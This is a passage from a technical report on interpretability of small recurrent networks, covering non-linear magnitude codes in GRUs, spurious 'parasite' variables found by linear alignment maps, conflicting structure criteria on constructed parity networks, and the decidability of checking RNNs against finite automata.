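An obvious remedy for maps that are too free is to allow only linear ones, but these can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones essentially all.

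Csordás and colleagues first expected the networks to use a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. They looked for these subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates each position gets. They then searched for subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both searches failed on the smallest networks, so they proposed that the networks store position as magnitude. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

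| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The idea came from how the gates behaved, which control how much of each new symbol enters the hidden state. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different steps, so different units held different positions. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered in the same directions as the one before, but at a smaller scale.

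Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this code in which the scale falls by a factor of 0.4 at each position. If the symbol a is the vector (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), the sequence a, b, a becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The first entry is larger, so the network outputs a. It then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). Now the second entry is larger, so the network outputs b and subtracts 0.4 from that entry, which leaves (0.16, 0). The last output is therefore a. With a factor below 0.5, all the later symbols together weigh less than the current one, so the current symbol always has the largest entry. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

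No linear subspace isolates the second symbol. For sequences of three symbols, the state's two entries always add up to 1.56, so the state contains only one independent number, and the three symbols are like its digits. Swapping that number replaces all three symbols at once.

One can still change the second symbol alone by adding the difference between the new symbol and the old one at the right scale. Turning b into a means adding 0.4 × (1, -1), which gives (1.56, 0), the code for a, a, a. For the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues kept the GRU's weights fixed and learned a vector for each symbol and a rule for the scale at each position. Accuracy dropped to 21% when they held two of the scaling terms constant instead of learning them.

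The success of this intervention does not show which code a network uses. The intervention also worked on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position. It worked 98% of the time on 1,024-unit networks that never received their own outputs as input, although those networks cannot peel off layers in this way. The proposed explanation is that all the networks close their gates in sequence, so a smooth change of scale can roughly imitate what happens in each.

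The case for the smallest networks depends on several results together. The search for subspaces can work at that size, since it succeeded 95% of the time for pairs of symbols in 64-unit networks trained without their own outputs. On the ordinary 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a standard nonlinear probe 4%, and a probe that removes one symbol at a time 97%.

The small networks also have a plausible reason to use such a code. Thirty symbols in nine positions require 270 distinguishable directions, which is a lot for 64 units. With a magnitude code, 30 are enough. An analyst who allowed only linear maps would have found no variables in a network that does its task almost perfectly. (The count-matching GRUs that failed with rotations but passed with general linear maps are a milder case.)

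### Parasite features

Linear maps can also be too free. *Parasite Features* starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose someone adds a unit that is -1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot change the model's outputs. But a linear map can define a variable that takes its value from the new unit and acts on the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping in this variable's value from a sentence with a feminine subject then makes the verb plural, as if the model followed a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

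A parasite feature is a variable of this kind. It joins a direction that detects some property of the input to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Real networks don't need the extra unit, because they already contain many directions that separate inputs by some property.

Suppose a network that adds numbers has the hidden state (c, s). The value of c is 1 if adding the last digits produces a carry and 0 if not, and the rest of the network never uses it. The value of s is 0 on every input, but setting it to 1 raises the answer by 10 and setting it to -1 lowers it by 10. An analyst uses an invertible linear map to get the new coordinates c and s - c, and swaps only the first. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, c goes from 1 to 0. Because s - c has to stay at -1, s goes from 0 to -1. The answer changes from 91 to 81, as it should if the network had lost its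 carry. Every other swap also succeeds, even though the network never uses c.

A rotation can join the same two directions, but it moves s by at most half as much. *Parasite Features* proves that such maps exist for both classes, under stricter conditions for rotations. For linear maps, the main condition comes from two requirements on the factor k by which the map amplifies the detecting direction:

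k × 2D > M + S

k × W < G

Here 2D is the smallest distance between the two classes of input along the detecting direction, and W is the width of a class. S is how far along the steering direction a state must be to change the output, M is the largest value that occurs there naturally, and G is the smallest gap between a natural state and the threshold. The first line ensures that a swap between classes changes the output, and the second that a swap within a class doesn't. Some k satisfies both if

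G / W > (M + S) / 2D

So the more tightly the inputs cluster by a property, the easier it is to attach that property to an unrelated output.

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state and then applies any invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, this map made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb. Llama-3.1-8B is over 99% accurate on two-digit sums. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, but the new map found one that worked well.

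To check whether this carry was real, the researchers moved hidden states to every part of the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but both lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. By contrast, in subject-verb agreement, which is a genuine case, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

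Removing the two dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. The same carry detector could also change answers by amounts other than 10, though a real carry should change them only by 10.

A similar dispute began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues described interpretability illusions. An illusion of this kind combines two directions, one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that never varies on natural inputs but can change the output. The (c, s) network is an exact example. Makelov and colleagues considered such variables unfaithful because they use directions that have no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie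 partly along such directions. The parity network supports this reply, because it uses parity even though its natural odd and even states differ partly along (2, 1), a direction that has no effect on its output.

*Parasite Features* avoids this objection. It treats the variable as spurious because the detecting and steering directions are causally unrelated, even if the network uses the detecting direction and the steering direction is active on ordinary inputs. Its weakness is that it doesn't formally define "causally unrelated". The verdict is easy for gender and verb number, but a carry and a change of 10 are related ideas, so the verdict there depends on the geometry and the removal test.

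### Proposed limits on the map

Researchers have proposed several ways to restrict the map. They differ in which of these cases they exclude:

| Limit | Maps built from exceptions | Magnitude code | Parasite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps only | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Charge for complexity | Excluded if the exceptions are many | Allowed at a price | Allowed |
| Success on new inputs and swaps | Excluded if the map has memorised them | Allowed | Mostly allowed |
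| Fixed blocks | Excluded if the map mixes blocks | Allowed within one block | Excluded if the two directions are in different blocks |

The usual argument for requiring a linear map is that the rest of a network can easily use whatever a weighted sum can read. This is reasonable for a recurrent network, since its update begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. But the rest of the update is nonlinear, and the magnitude code works because the network can read one symbol, subtract it and then read the next.

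A penalty on the map's complexity would count less against that code. For 64 units, the magnitude intervention needs 2,176 learned parameters, compared with 2,016 free parameters for a rotation. The penalty would be largest for maps like those in the proof, which need a separate entry for every combination that a swap can create.

Penalizing description length would not necessarily exclude the exception in the parity example. If exchanging the two labels takes 50 bits, and correcting the linear map's mistakes takes about 0.34 bits per swap, including the exception makes the total description shorter after about 150 swaps. The penalty leads to the right verdict only if the analyst also tries other programs. A program that outputs B - A needs neither the exception nor the corrections, so it is the shortest description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to decide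 how many bits a percentage point of IIA should be worth, and notes that the similar debate about probes, which produced control tasks among other remedies, never settled the question either.

Geiger, Harding and Icard favour limiting the map by requiring it to generalise, because they want explanations that hold in new cases. The sentence task shows why the test cases must differ substantially from the training cases. Maps for untrained models succeeded on unseen test sentences, but IIA was low when the test used names absent from training. For a recurrent network, one could fit the map on short strings and test it on much longer ones, with swaps at steps not used in fitting.

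This test detects memorisation but not every spurious map. The exception in the parity network works at any length, because longer strings only repeat the same four combinations of A and B. The carry variable in Llama also worked on sums that were not used to train the map.

The most recent proposal starts from blocks, which are groups of coordinates that each stand for one concept. Some learning methods can recover such blocks under suitable assumptions, although the coordinates inside each block remain arbitrary. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on a given set of blocks exactly when it applies an invertible function within each block and then reorders the coordinates. This holds as long as the analyst keeps track of where each block went.

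Their counterexample for other changes uses two one-bit blocks, x1 and x2, recoded as y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying y2 into y1 instead of giving y1 a fixed value, and reading x1 requires both blocks. Replacing the two totals in the counting networks with their difference and one of the totals mixes blocks in the same way, so the two counting programs would no longer be interchangeable.

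A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, if a concept is the XOR of two bits in a block, adding the same bit from another block to both does not change the concept. The theorem shows only that each such change breaks at least one abstraction.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between small networks trained separately on the same artificial data. They trained one reference network and ten others, of which four reconstructed the data well enough to use. When transferred, an edit to one block of the reference network had nearly the intended effect in all four, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The networks' design matched the process that generated the data, which made the blocks easier to find than they would be in an ordinary recurrent network.

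Fixed blocks would exclude the false carry in the (c, s) example if c and s belonged to different blocks. But the theorem takes the blocks, the concepts and a correct abstraction as given. It therefore determines which maps are interchangeable once an analyst has a good one, but not how to find that first good map.

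## Networks on which the criteria give different verdicts

Even if analysts agreed on which maps to permit, the four criteria could still give different verdicts on the same network. This can happen even when every map is linear and the analyst knows every weight. Many of these conflicts turn on whether structure lies in what a network computes or in how it computes it. The minimal automaton depends only on the network's outputs, whereas the criteria based on modules and swaps depend on its weights and hidden states. The conflict is easiest to see in two networks that give the same outputs but work differently inside.

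### One task with four units or sixteen

The task is to report the parities of two independent streams of bits, A and B. One network has four units, two for each stream. A second network has 16 units, one for each combination of the two current parities and the latest pair of bits. At every step, the unit for the current combination is at 1 and the other 15 are at 0.

Let s be a pair of parities, u a pair of bits, and r the pair of parities that turns into s when the network reads u. The unit with the label (s, u) follows the rule

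new h(s, u) = ReLU(total of the four old units for parities r - number of latest bits that differ from u)

The total is 1 if the parities were r and 0 otherwise, so the unit comes on only if the parities were r and the latest bits are u. This is an ordinary ReLU update, because the number of differing bits is a weighted sum of the two input bits plus a constant. At the start, only the unit for two even parities and the bits 0, 0 is on. The readout for A adds up the eight units whose label has A odd, and the readout for B does the same for B.

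If both parities are even and the next bits are 1 for A and 0 for B, the unit for "A odd, B even, latest bits 1, 0" comes on. If the bits after that are both 1, the unit for "A even, B odd, latest bits 1, 1" replaces it.

This network reaches 16 hidden states, and the four-unit network reaches nine. In both, states with the same two parities have the same future outputs, so both networks reduce to the same four-state automaton. They are therefore equally structured under the minimal-automaton criterion.

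Linear probes also read each parity perfectly from both networks. The networks differ on other variables, such as whether the two parities agree. A linear probe can read this variable perfectly from the 16-unit network, along with any other variable that depends only on the label. The best linear probe on the four-unit network is right 75% of the time on random bits, because it can only add a contribution from stream A to a contribution from stream B. A researcher who happened to test this variable would conclude that the 16-unit network was better organised.

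The modules criterion gives the opposite ranking. All 16 units receive both input bits, so no group of units belongs to one stream. Newman's Q is 1/2 for the four-unit network but -0.03 for the 16-unit network when its units are grouped by the current parity of A. Some other divisions give a higher Q. For example, one group could contain the seven units for steps into or out of the state where both parities are even, plus the unit for staying in one of the other states. If the remaining eight units form the second group, Q is about 0.17, but neither group corresponds to a stream.

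Silencing any single unit breaks both outputs. The first time that unit should turn on, all 16 units are at 0 instead, and they stay at 0. From then on, both readouts indicate an even count.

### Swapping one parity

In the four-unit network, swapping units 1 and 2 transfers A's parity exactly and leaves B's unchanged. No linear swap can do this in the 16-unit network. The reason can be seen in four totals, each the sum of the four units for one pair of parities. The totals are listed in the order even-even, even-odd, odd-even and odd-odd, with A's parity first.

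If B is even, changing A from even to odd turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0), a change of (-1, 0, 1, 0). If B is odd, it turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 1), a change of (0, -1, 0, 1). The right change therefore depends on both the source, which supplies A's parity, and the base, which supplies B's.

A linear swap applies a fixed linear function to the source and to the base, and adds the difference between the two results to the base. If the source and the base have the same A parity, the swap must change nothing, whatever their B parities are. The function must then give the same result for even-even as for even-odd, and the same for odd-even as for odd-odd. But in that case the swap adds the same vector every time A goes from even to odd, and the two cases above need different vectors. (ReLU erases leftover negative values at the next step, but this leeway is too small to make up the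 difference.)

The plain swap, along the direction that separates odd A from even A, turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves three of the four joint states tied at 0.5. The readouts are still correct at this step, with 1 for A and 0 for B. At the next step, ReLU sets the -0.5 to 0. From then on, each readout gives 1 when its count should be odd, but 0.5 instead of 0 when it should be even.

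In half of all cases, the source and the base have the same A parity, and the swap changes nothing. In the other half, the swap almost always gives the wrong result if the network reads enough further bits. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on long continuations is therefore about 50%, the same as for a swap that has no effect.

This failure depends on how strictly one reads the outputs. With a cut-off of 0.75 between even and odd, every answer after a plain swap would be right, so the swap transfers A's parity. But it leaves the network in a state that no input produces, with outputs it never gives in normal operation. This happens because part of the hidden state encodes whether the two parities agree. Changing A alone should reverse that part, but the swap leaves it unchanged.

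A nonlinear map avoids the problem because it can act as a lookup table that specifies which of the 16 units to switch on for each pair of source and base. The network then continues correctly from a state that it also reaches in normal operation.

| Test | Four units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal automaton | Four states | The same four states |
| Reached states | 9 | 16 |
| Linear probe for each parity | 100% | 100% |
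| Linear probe for whether the parities agree | 75% | 100% |
| Division of the weights by stream | Complete | None |
| Silencing one unit | One output fails | Both outputs fail |
| Linear swap of one parity | Exact | Never exact |
| Swap with a free map | Exact | Exact |

### Whether the inside matters when the outputs are the same

The layout of the units in these two networks matters when someone changes a network, but not when someone only runs it, because the two networks' outputs never differ. For a person who only runs them, it is reasonable to define structure by what a network computes. By that criterion, the two networks have the same structure, and the layout of their units matters no more than the choice of programming language.

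Suppose we retrain only the readout for A to give 2 instead of 1 for an odd count, using sequences in which stream B is all zeros. In the four-unit network, the readout weights for units 1 and 2 change from (1, -2) to (2, -4), and the new rule holds for any B stream. In the 16-unit network, only two of the eight units for an odd A are active during this training. Their readout weights change to 2 while the other six stay at 1, so the network still gives the old answer for an odd A whenever B is odd.

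*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduces terms for this difference. A representation is fractured if it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart. The 16-unit network is fractured because it stores the rule "a 1 flips A's parity" separately for each state of B.

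The evidence from Kumar and colleagues comes from feedforward networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activation can be displayed as a picture in the same way. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight smoothly opens and closes the mouth. Changing weights in the trained network mostly distorts the picture without preserving any of its regularities.

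These networks are not recurrent, and a person has to judge whether a distortion is "meaningful". People had also selected the Picbreeder images over many generations, which probably favoured networks in which small changes produce recognisable variations. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. The pair of skulls is still good evidence for the narrower claim that two networks can give identical outputs on every input and have very different hidden units.

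A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), tested whether the difference has measurable consequences. It compared networks that compute y = |x|, some built by hand to use the symmetry and others trained from scratch. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained each network towards a slightly different slope and back, using only non-negative inputs, and then measured its error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images.

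The advantage is limited, because gradient descent can break the symmetry even in a hand-built network if the new slope is too far from the old one. Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting by training fresh networks to copy the hidden representations of the unified ones. This makes it more likely that the representation itself is responsible, rather than the different origins of the hand-built and Picbreeder networks.

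The difference can also be impossible to detect from outside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a feedforward chain that respond identically to an input two steps later. Integrated information, the paper's measure of how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish the two, however many trials are run, but recording one interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

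How a network computes is a matter of fact, and it affects what happens when someone edits or retrains the network. Nobody can predict those effects from the minimal automaton alone.

### A trained network with 432 parameters

The criteria give less clear-cut verdicts on a trained network than on the constructed pair, where each verdict follows from weights chosen by hand. M(16,10), the 432-parameter network from AlgZoo, has 16 ReLU units. Its task is to read ten numbers and output the position of the second-largest, which it does correctly on 95.3% of random inputs.

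ARC found five units that receive almost nothing from the other 11. Two of them, units 2 and 4, form a smaller circuit of their own. If x is the latest number, their update is approximately

new h2 = ReLU(h2 + h4)

new h4 = ReLU(x - h2 - h4)

The sum h2 + h4 is the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. On the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, unit 2 takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and unit 4 takes the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.

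The other three units use this running maximum. Unit 7 holds approximately the maximum of all numbers so far, minus the latest number. Unit 6 holds the same quantity, except that its maximum leaves out the second-to-last number, and unit 1's maximum leaves out the third-to-last. These maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

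This led ARC to build a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima and is 99% accurate. The hand-built network needs 22 units, so the trained network, which has only 16, cannot be using the same complete set in the same way. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to hand-built ones. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated units.

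The criteria therefore disagree about this network. The five units are a module in one direction, since one can work out their values without knowing those of the other units. They also match variables that people can name. But nobody has used this to produce a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, so the network remains unexplained by ARC's standard.

Readers of ARC's post in January 2026 took the analysis further. One of them, in the comments under ARC's post, studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8, and modelled the signal that each receives through the recurrent weights as

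a × (largest number so far) + b × (second-largest so far, or 0 if it is negative)

The coefficients a and b depend on the unit and on how long ago the largest number arrived. The formula fits with an R² of 0.992, though the figure is closer to 0.95 for some subsets of the data. This suggests that the second-largest value is present in the network. However, having separate coefficients for every delay makes the formula flexible, and the reader fitted them to the network's activity instead of deriving them from its weights. The fit also doesn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is what it has to output.

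Another reader, Martin Keane, silenced units and found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy. This is compatible with a nearly isolated group of five, because those units are isolated only in what they receive, and the other units can still depend on them. Silencing a unit also puts the network into states it does not normally enter. When Keane instead set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes seem to come from interference by the eight smaller numbers.

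In his account, the network encodes its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. The hidden state follows a similar spiral over time in both cases, and its angle on the spiral indicates a position. An offset about a quarter of the size separates the two orders and moves the answer from one position to the other. Three directions account for 94 to 98% of the variation in the output scores when the largest number comes first, while a single direction accounts for 87 to 93% when the second-largest comes first.

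In M(16,10), the spiral and the offset lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. The offset's main direction nearly coincides with the spiral's second direction (cosine 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), and its second direction is fairly close to the spiral's main one (0.67). An analyst looking for perpendicular subspaces for position and order would find no clean division, but one who started from the weights of units 2 and 4 would find a fairly clean division elsewhere in the network. Whether the network counts as modular therefore depends on which part the analyst examines.

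ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close to a mechanistic estimate, but that he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights, not just observe them. He then worked out which units stay active after each large input, which makes the remaining steps linear and easier to analyse, but this is not yet an estimate.

ARC posed M(16,10) as an open challenge, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have reported meeting it. The closest result is still ARC's work on random feedforward networks, where its algorithms sometimes match sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

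### Whether equal performance brings equal internals

Conflicts between the criteria would matter less if training always led to the same hidden organisation for a given task, because one could analyse the typical solution once. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early test of this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the type of network, the activation function, the size and the penalty on large weights, with 30 random starting points for each combination.

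One of the two comparisons between the networks was geometric. It kept the directions in which hidden activity varied most and measured how well a linear map could match them between two networks. By this measure, the networks grouped by type and activation function. On one task, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than either was to tanh networks. Geometric similarity can therefore reflect a network's design more than what it has learned.

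The networks were much more alike in the other comparison, which was of their fixed points and the routes that connect them. In a memory task with three independent bits, nearly all had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable fixed points between them that direct the state to the right one.

Part of this agreement comes from the task, because eight combinations need eight distinguishable memories and the minimal automaton has eight states. The routes through the unstable points are more interesting, since the outputs alone do not require them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were under 10% of the total but were the most likely to disagree. The agreement was less complete in a task where the network must add up one of two noisy signals. Plain networks used a single direction for the running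 total, while gated networks spread it over many.

Even stable fixed points may result more from ordinary training than from the tasks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that was linearly predictable from that of the earlier networks. The resulting networks stored information in subspaces that change over time instead of in fixed points. They also encoded the task variables less linearly, so they would count as less structured under a linear probe, yet they sometimes generalised better than ordinary networks to difficult new conditions.

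Huang and Rajan measured the variation among 3,400 plain tanh networks on four tasks. They compared how the hidden states change over time, how similar the recurrent weights are, and how much the networks' errors vary when the trials (or the delays within them) are twice as long as in training.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
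| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty on rank or on total weight size | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes the network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Larger networks tend to change their features less, so Huang and Rajan kept the strength of feature learning fixed, and the effect of more units still held.

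In the first two rows, a harder task makes the dynamics more similar across networks while the weights grow further apart, so a test based on dynamics and a test based on weights could disagree about whether two networks have the same solution. Some of the distance between weights may not be real, though, because the measure allows for reordering the units but not for flipping the sign of a tanh unit and all its connections, which also leaves the function unchanged.

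In the second row, stronger feature learning made the dynamics more similar on trials like those in training, but made the errors on longer trials more varied. Similar hidden dynamics on familiar inputs are therefore weak evidence that two networks will behave alike on new ones. Huang and Rajan suspect that strong feature learning leads to overfitting.

The most direct evidence on parity comes from He and colleagues, who trained 30 gated networks with six units each. All the networks were 100% accurate on six-bit sequences. The researchers tested every set of units with interchange interventions after the third bit. The smallest set for which the interventions succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

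These counts somewhat exaggerate the differences. They count whole units, so a network that stores parity along a single direction spread over four units would count as needing four. The 90% threshold can also turn a small change in the weights into a change of verdict. In one network, the smallest set went from four units to three between two points in training, though accuracy was 100% at both. Even so, swapping two units worked in ten networks and failed in the other 20, although all 30 had the same design, task and score.

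*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same objective, but the group of units that produced the slow theta rhythm remained fairly independent in most runs. Reporting which features recur across many training runs is safer than describing one network as the solution to a task.

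### Conflicts that follow from the definitions and conflicts that researchers have only observed

The two constructed networks prove that some of the criteria conflict. The 16-unit network has the same minimal automaton as the four-unit one, but it has no division by stream and no exact linear swap of one parity. Reducing to a small automaton therefore does not imply either of the other two properties. A perfect linear probe for a variable also does not imply that a linear swap of that variable will work. These results are proved for every input of every length.

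The verdicts depend on requiring the map to be linear. Without that requirement, the 16-unit network passes the swap test, and the conflict with the automaton disappears. The conflict with the modules criterion remains if a module is defined as a group of units, because each unit reads both streams.

A network cannot have a program as an exact causal abstraction and also fail a probing test for that program's variables, provided the probe is flexible enough. Each variable is by definition a function of some part of the hidden state, so such a probe can read it. Perfect IIA alone does not guarantee that the variables can be read, because it compares only outputs.

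The conflicts in M(16,10) have a different status. The five-unit circuit is present in the network's weights, but no one has yet found a good estimate, and a better method could remove the conflict. The differences between networks trained on the same task are also only observations, and Huang and Rajan could increase or reduce them by changing the training.

The proof shows that the two criteria can disagree, but they may not do so often, because training might rarely produce anything like the 16-unit network. Its squared weights add up to 136, against 36 for the four-unit network, so a penalty on large weights would favour the four-unit network, which has modules. A penalty on activity would favour the 16-unit network, because its squared activity always adds up to 1, while that of the four-unit network averages 3.5 on random bits. (Rescaling the units would change these figures.) Qian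 and Pehlevan likewise found that small weights and low activity led to opposite designs in their memory task. They also found that the networks with the least activity were the most sensitive to noise, so a requirement of robustness would also influence which organisation a network ends up with.

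## What can be checked on a small recurrent network

The verdicts on the four-unit and 16-unit parity networks have been proved for inputs of any length, but trained networks rarely allow such proofs. For most of them, a researcher can check every input up to some length and a sample of longer ones. It matters whether a claim rests on a proof, an exhaustive check up to some length, or a sample.

### What can be proved

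A search for a proof starts from the initial hidden state, applies each input symbol, and records each new state. It then does the same from every new state. If new states stop appearing, the network is a finite automaton and can be compared quickly with another automaton. For the two-unit parity network, the search takes six updates.

No computer program can correctly determine, for every pair of recurrent network and automaton, whether the two give every string the same weight, so the problem is undecidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved this in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* for networks with one layer of ReLU units, rational parameters, and hidden states stored with unlimited precision. Their networks are language models, which compute a string's weight by multiplying the weights of its symbols.

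The proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

1. A single unit can store a stack of bits as the digits of a fraction in base 4. Siegelmann and Sontag had shown in 1995 that a network with two such stacks can imitate any Turing machine.
2. One further unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and switches to 1 if the machine halts.
3. While that unit is at 0, the network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1), and so does a simple automaton with one state.
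4. If the unit switches to 1, the weights no longer agree. A program that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

The equivalence of such a network and an automaton is undecidable, so no program can compute a distance between them that is zero exactly when they are equivalent. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had already proved that the equivalence of two networks is undecidable.

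Most of the networks in this report accept or reject strings instead of weighting them. A language model can be turned into such a network by having it accept every string whose weight reaches a cut-off. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open question whether it is decidable if the resulting network matches an ordinary automaton. Their other results seem to show that this is undecidable for ReLU networks. An automaton that rejects everything matches the network if and only if no string reaches the cut-off, and they cite a proof that this condition is undecidable. They also leave the question open for tanh and sigmoid units.

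*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a thesis that restates the proof, points out that the weights in these constructions need only finite precision. The unlimited digits are in the hidden state, and real computers round them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a network with D units of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, so equivalence at finite precision is decidable in principle.

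This bound on the number of states is too large to be useful by itself. Two units of 32 bits give 2^64 states, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and 16 units give about 10^154. Software engineers have methods for distinguishing a proposed automaton from every other machine with at most m states, but according to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the work they require grows exponentially with m. These methods help only when there is reason to believe that m is small.

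A trained network may keep producing states that differ in the last few digits, so the search for reached states never ends. One can then look for regions like those in Casey's theorem, where all states in a region give the same output and each symbol sends the whole region into a single region. A finite set of such regions, one of which contains the initial state, gives an automaton that is correct for strings of every length. For a ReLU network and regions with flat sides, a computer can check these conditions exactly. A failed search does not prove that no suitable regions exist.

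Limiting the length of the strings also makes the question decidable, since only finitely many strings remain. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. Their proof uses a one-letter alphabet, so the difficulty comes from the length of the strings rather than their number. A length limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but a string that long takes a million steps to run. This difficulty does not arise for strings of up to ten bits.

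A more encouraging result holds for language models whose weights are true probabilities, adding up to 1 over all strings. For any computable activation function, an algorithm can decide whether some string's probability under the network differs from its probability under the automaton by more than c. The algorithm compares the two probabilities one string at a time until the strings checked have a total probability of at least 1 - c under each model. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c under either model, so the difference cannot exceed c.

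With a limit on string length, this question is NP-hard, even at finite precision and for LSTMs and GRUs. The difficulty comes from the automaton in the proof, which can follow several paths on the same string and encodes a hard logic problem. The network has only two units and ignores its input. The result therefore provides little evidence about the deterministic automata that most extraction methods produce.

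### What can be enumerated

With k symbols, the number of strings up to length L, including the empty string, is

(k^(L+1) - 1) / (k - 1)

There are 2,047 binary strings of up to 10 bits, including the empty string. Checking whether the hidden states of every two strings may merge involves 2,047 × 2,046 / 2 pairs, or about 2.1 million. For an alphabet of k symbols, increasing the maximum length by one multiplies the number of strings by about k and the number of pairs by about k².

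| Symbols | Longest string | Strings | Pairs | Time at a million pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 2.1 million | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 15 | 65,535 | 2.1 billion | 36 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million | 2.2 trillion | 25 days |
| 4 | 10 | 1.4 million | 1 trillion | 11 days |
| 6 | 10 | 73 million | 2,600 trillion | 83 years |

Swapping tests take more computation. The source and the base have different roles, so each ordered pair of strings is a separate swap, and strings of up to ten bits give about 4.2 million. If one also runs the network on every string of up to five further bits, each swap has 63 outputs to check, or about 264 million in total. A laptop can still do this for a small network.

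Finding the states the network reaches before testing swaps takes much less computation than testing every pair of strings, because two strings that lead to the same state give the same results in every swap. The four-unit network for two streams of bits has four possible inputs at each step, so strings up to length 10 would give about a trillion pairs. But the network reaches only nine states, so 81 swaps cover every pair of states.

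None of this works for a network that takes real numbers as input, such as those in AlgZoo, because nobody can list all the inputs. But if the units are ReLU, one can check each linear region instead of each input, because one formula covers all the inputs in a region. ARC did this with the six wedges of the ten-parameter network.

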